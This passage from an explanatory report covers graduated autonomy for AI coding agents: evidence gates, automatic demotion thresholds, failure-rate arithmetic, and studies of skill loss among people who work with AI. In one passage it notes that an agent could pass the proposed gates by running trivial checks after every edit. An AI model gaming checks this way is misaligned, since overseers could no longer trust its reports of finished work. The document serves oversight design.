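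The sequence is a good model for other teams: withdraw the authority, find out what the old tests missed, test for it, and restore only part of the access. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI does not say how many sessions took place after access resumed, so nobody can use them to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. It also notes that the model might not repeat the same action in a replay, so a clean replay may be partly luck.

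Rare, severe failures are the hardest to rule out because a trial is seldom long enough. Suppose a wrong change to the shop's database costs $500,000, and the shop will accept an average loss of $2 per change. The failure rate then has to be below one in 250,000, and showing that would take 750,000 clean changes. If better backups reduced the loss to $5,000, the shop would need 7,500 clean changes, which would still take more than 12 years at 600 changes a year. Clean runs can justify more automation for frequent, minor tasks, but the shop should keep requiring a person's approval for database changes.

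If a severe failure happens, the team should lower the level at once, even after thousands of clean runs. One failure in 3,000 runs hardly changes the estimated rate, but its cause, such as a key with too much access, may put other tasks at risk.

### Gates for each level, and automatic demotion

Khan and Kumar K S propose using rules to make these decisions. In Soei, their system for recording what agents do, an agent could move up a level only after meeting a set of conditions called an evidence gate. The table simplifies their proposal.

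| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Apply every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approve its work | A record of which edits really succeeded |
| L2 | Hand back work without approval for each step | Review claims that lack evidence or conflict with it | Few unchecked edits and no leaked secrets |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Examine samples | A check behind at least 95% of the tasks it reports as done |
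| L4 | Merge and release code | Set the policy and review audits | Hidden tests that confirm the results, and signed records |

An agent would qualify for a level of automation for one class of task at a time. It would lose that level automatically if repeated tests or live results crossed a threshold, for example because a model upgrade led to more unchecked edits.

Most of this is still a design. Khan and Kumar K S built the record-keeping and the program that looks for checks, and applied them to one developer's sessions with one product. The records took up about a fifth as much space as the original logs, and the system detected a deliberate alteration. But the researchers have not built the collection of test tasks or the part that would grant and withdraw permission, so the gates and the automatic demotion remain untested. The 95% target is their proposal, not a finding, and the agents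 in the recorded sessions fell far short of it.

The prototype also records that a check was run but not whether the code passed. A failed test therefore counts as evidence, and an agent could score well by running a trivial check after every edit. The researchers list this as one of the first things to fix. Until it is fixed, a team that adopted the gates would need to add direct measures of harm.

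The shop can calculate how a threshold for lowering the tool's level trades missed problems against false alarms. Suppose developers normally reverse 2% of the tool's updates. If the shop lowers the level whenever they reverse six or more in a batch of 100, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of batches and catch a rise to 8% in about 82%. With a threshold of four, it would catch the rise 96% of the time but raise a false alarm in 14% of batches. The lower threshold is worthwhile if people can easily take over the work, because a false alarm then does little harm.

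### Whether people can take the work back

If the shop suddenly returned to level 4, most of its 600 updates a year would be left waiting, because the developer has time for only 100. More staff time would solve that part of the problem, but it would not help much if the developers no longer knew how to do the work.

The best evidence concerns people who are learning something new. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers worked on a task using an unfamiliar programming library and took a quiz soon afterward. Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, with the largest gap in debugging. The AI users finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

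Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to testing whether people can take work back from an agent. They had 54 computer science students build a small browser game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users' first versions met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code much less. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The agent users did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers accounted for the better code they started from.

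Both experiments were short. The students worked on one small program with an older model, GPT-4.1, and didn't know they would have to explain or extend the code. Another experiment suggests the gap persists for at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI earned better grades on the task than students without it (89% against 69%), but 48 hours later they scored lower on a test of what they remembered (39% against 52%).

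Studies outside programming suggest that a team's output with an agent is a poor guide to what the team could do if the agent were moved to a lower level of automation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to AI solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did alone.

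By contrast, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI while learning scored higher on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained after a week. How people use the tool may explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews randomised studies in which the gains were mostly among people who asked for explanations, and the losses mostly among those who asked for finished solutions. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may simply have asked better questions.

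Much less is known about whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the best-known case, from medicine. After clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. Critics replied that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients differed between the two periods. For software, the review found only usage data and people's own reports.

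Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they spend less effort breaking problems into parts, use debugging tools less and read less documentation, which suggests they get less practice. The survey did not test their skills. *Echoes of AI* (2025) warns that developers may end up with only a shallow understanding of their software.

No study can show whether the shop's own team could take over, so the shop has to test this itself. It could give developers a random tenth of all updates, about 60 a year, to handle without seeing the tool's answer. This would keep them in practice and continue the comparison from the original trial, so the shop would notice if the tool got worse. A few times a year, the engineers on duty could also repair a deliberately broken copy of the payment page without AI. If the repair takes four hours and the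 shop can be offline for only one, the shop should give people more of this work before it depends on them as the fallback.
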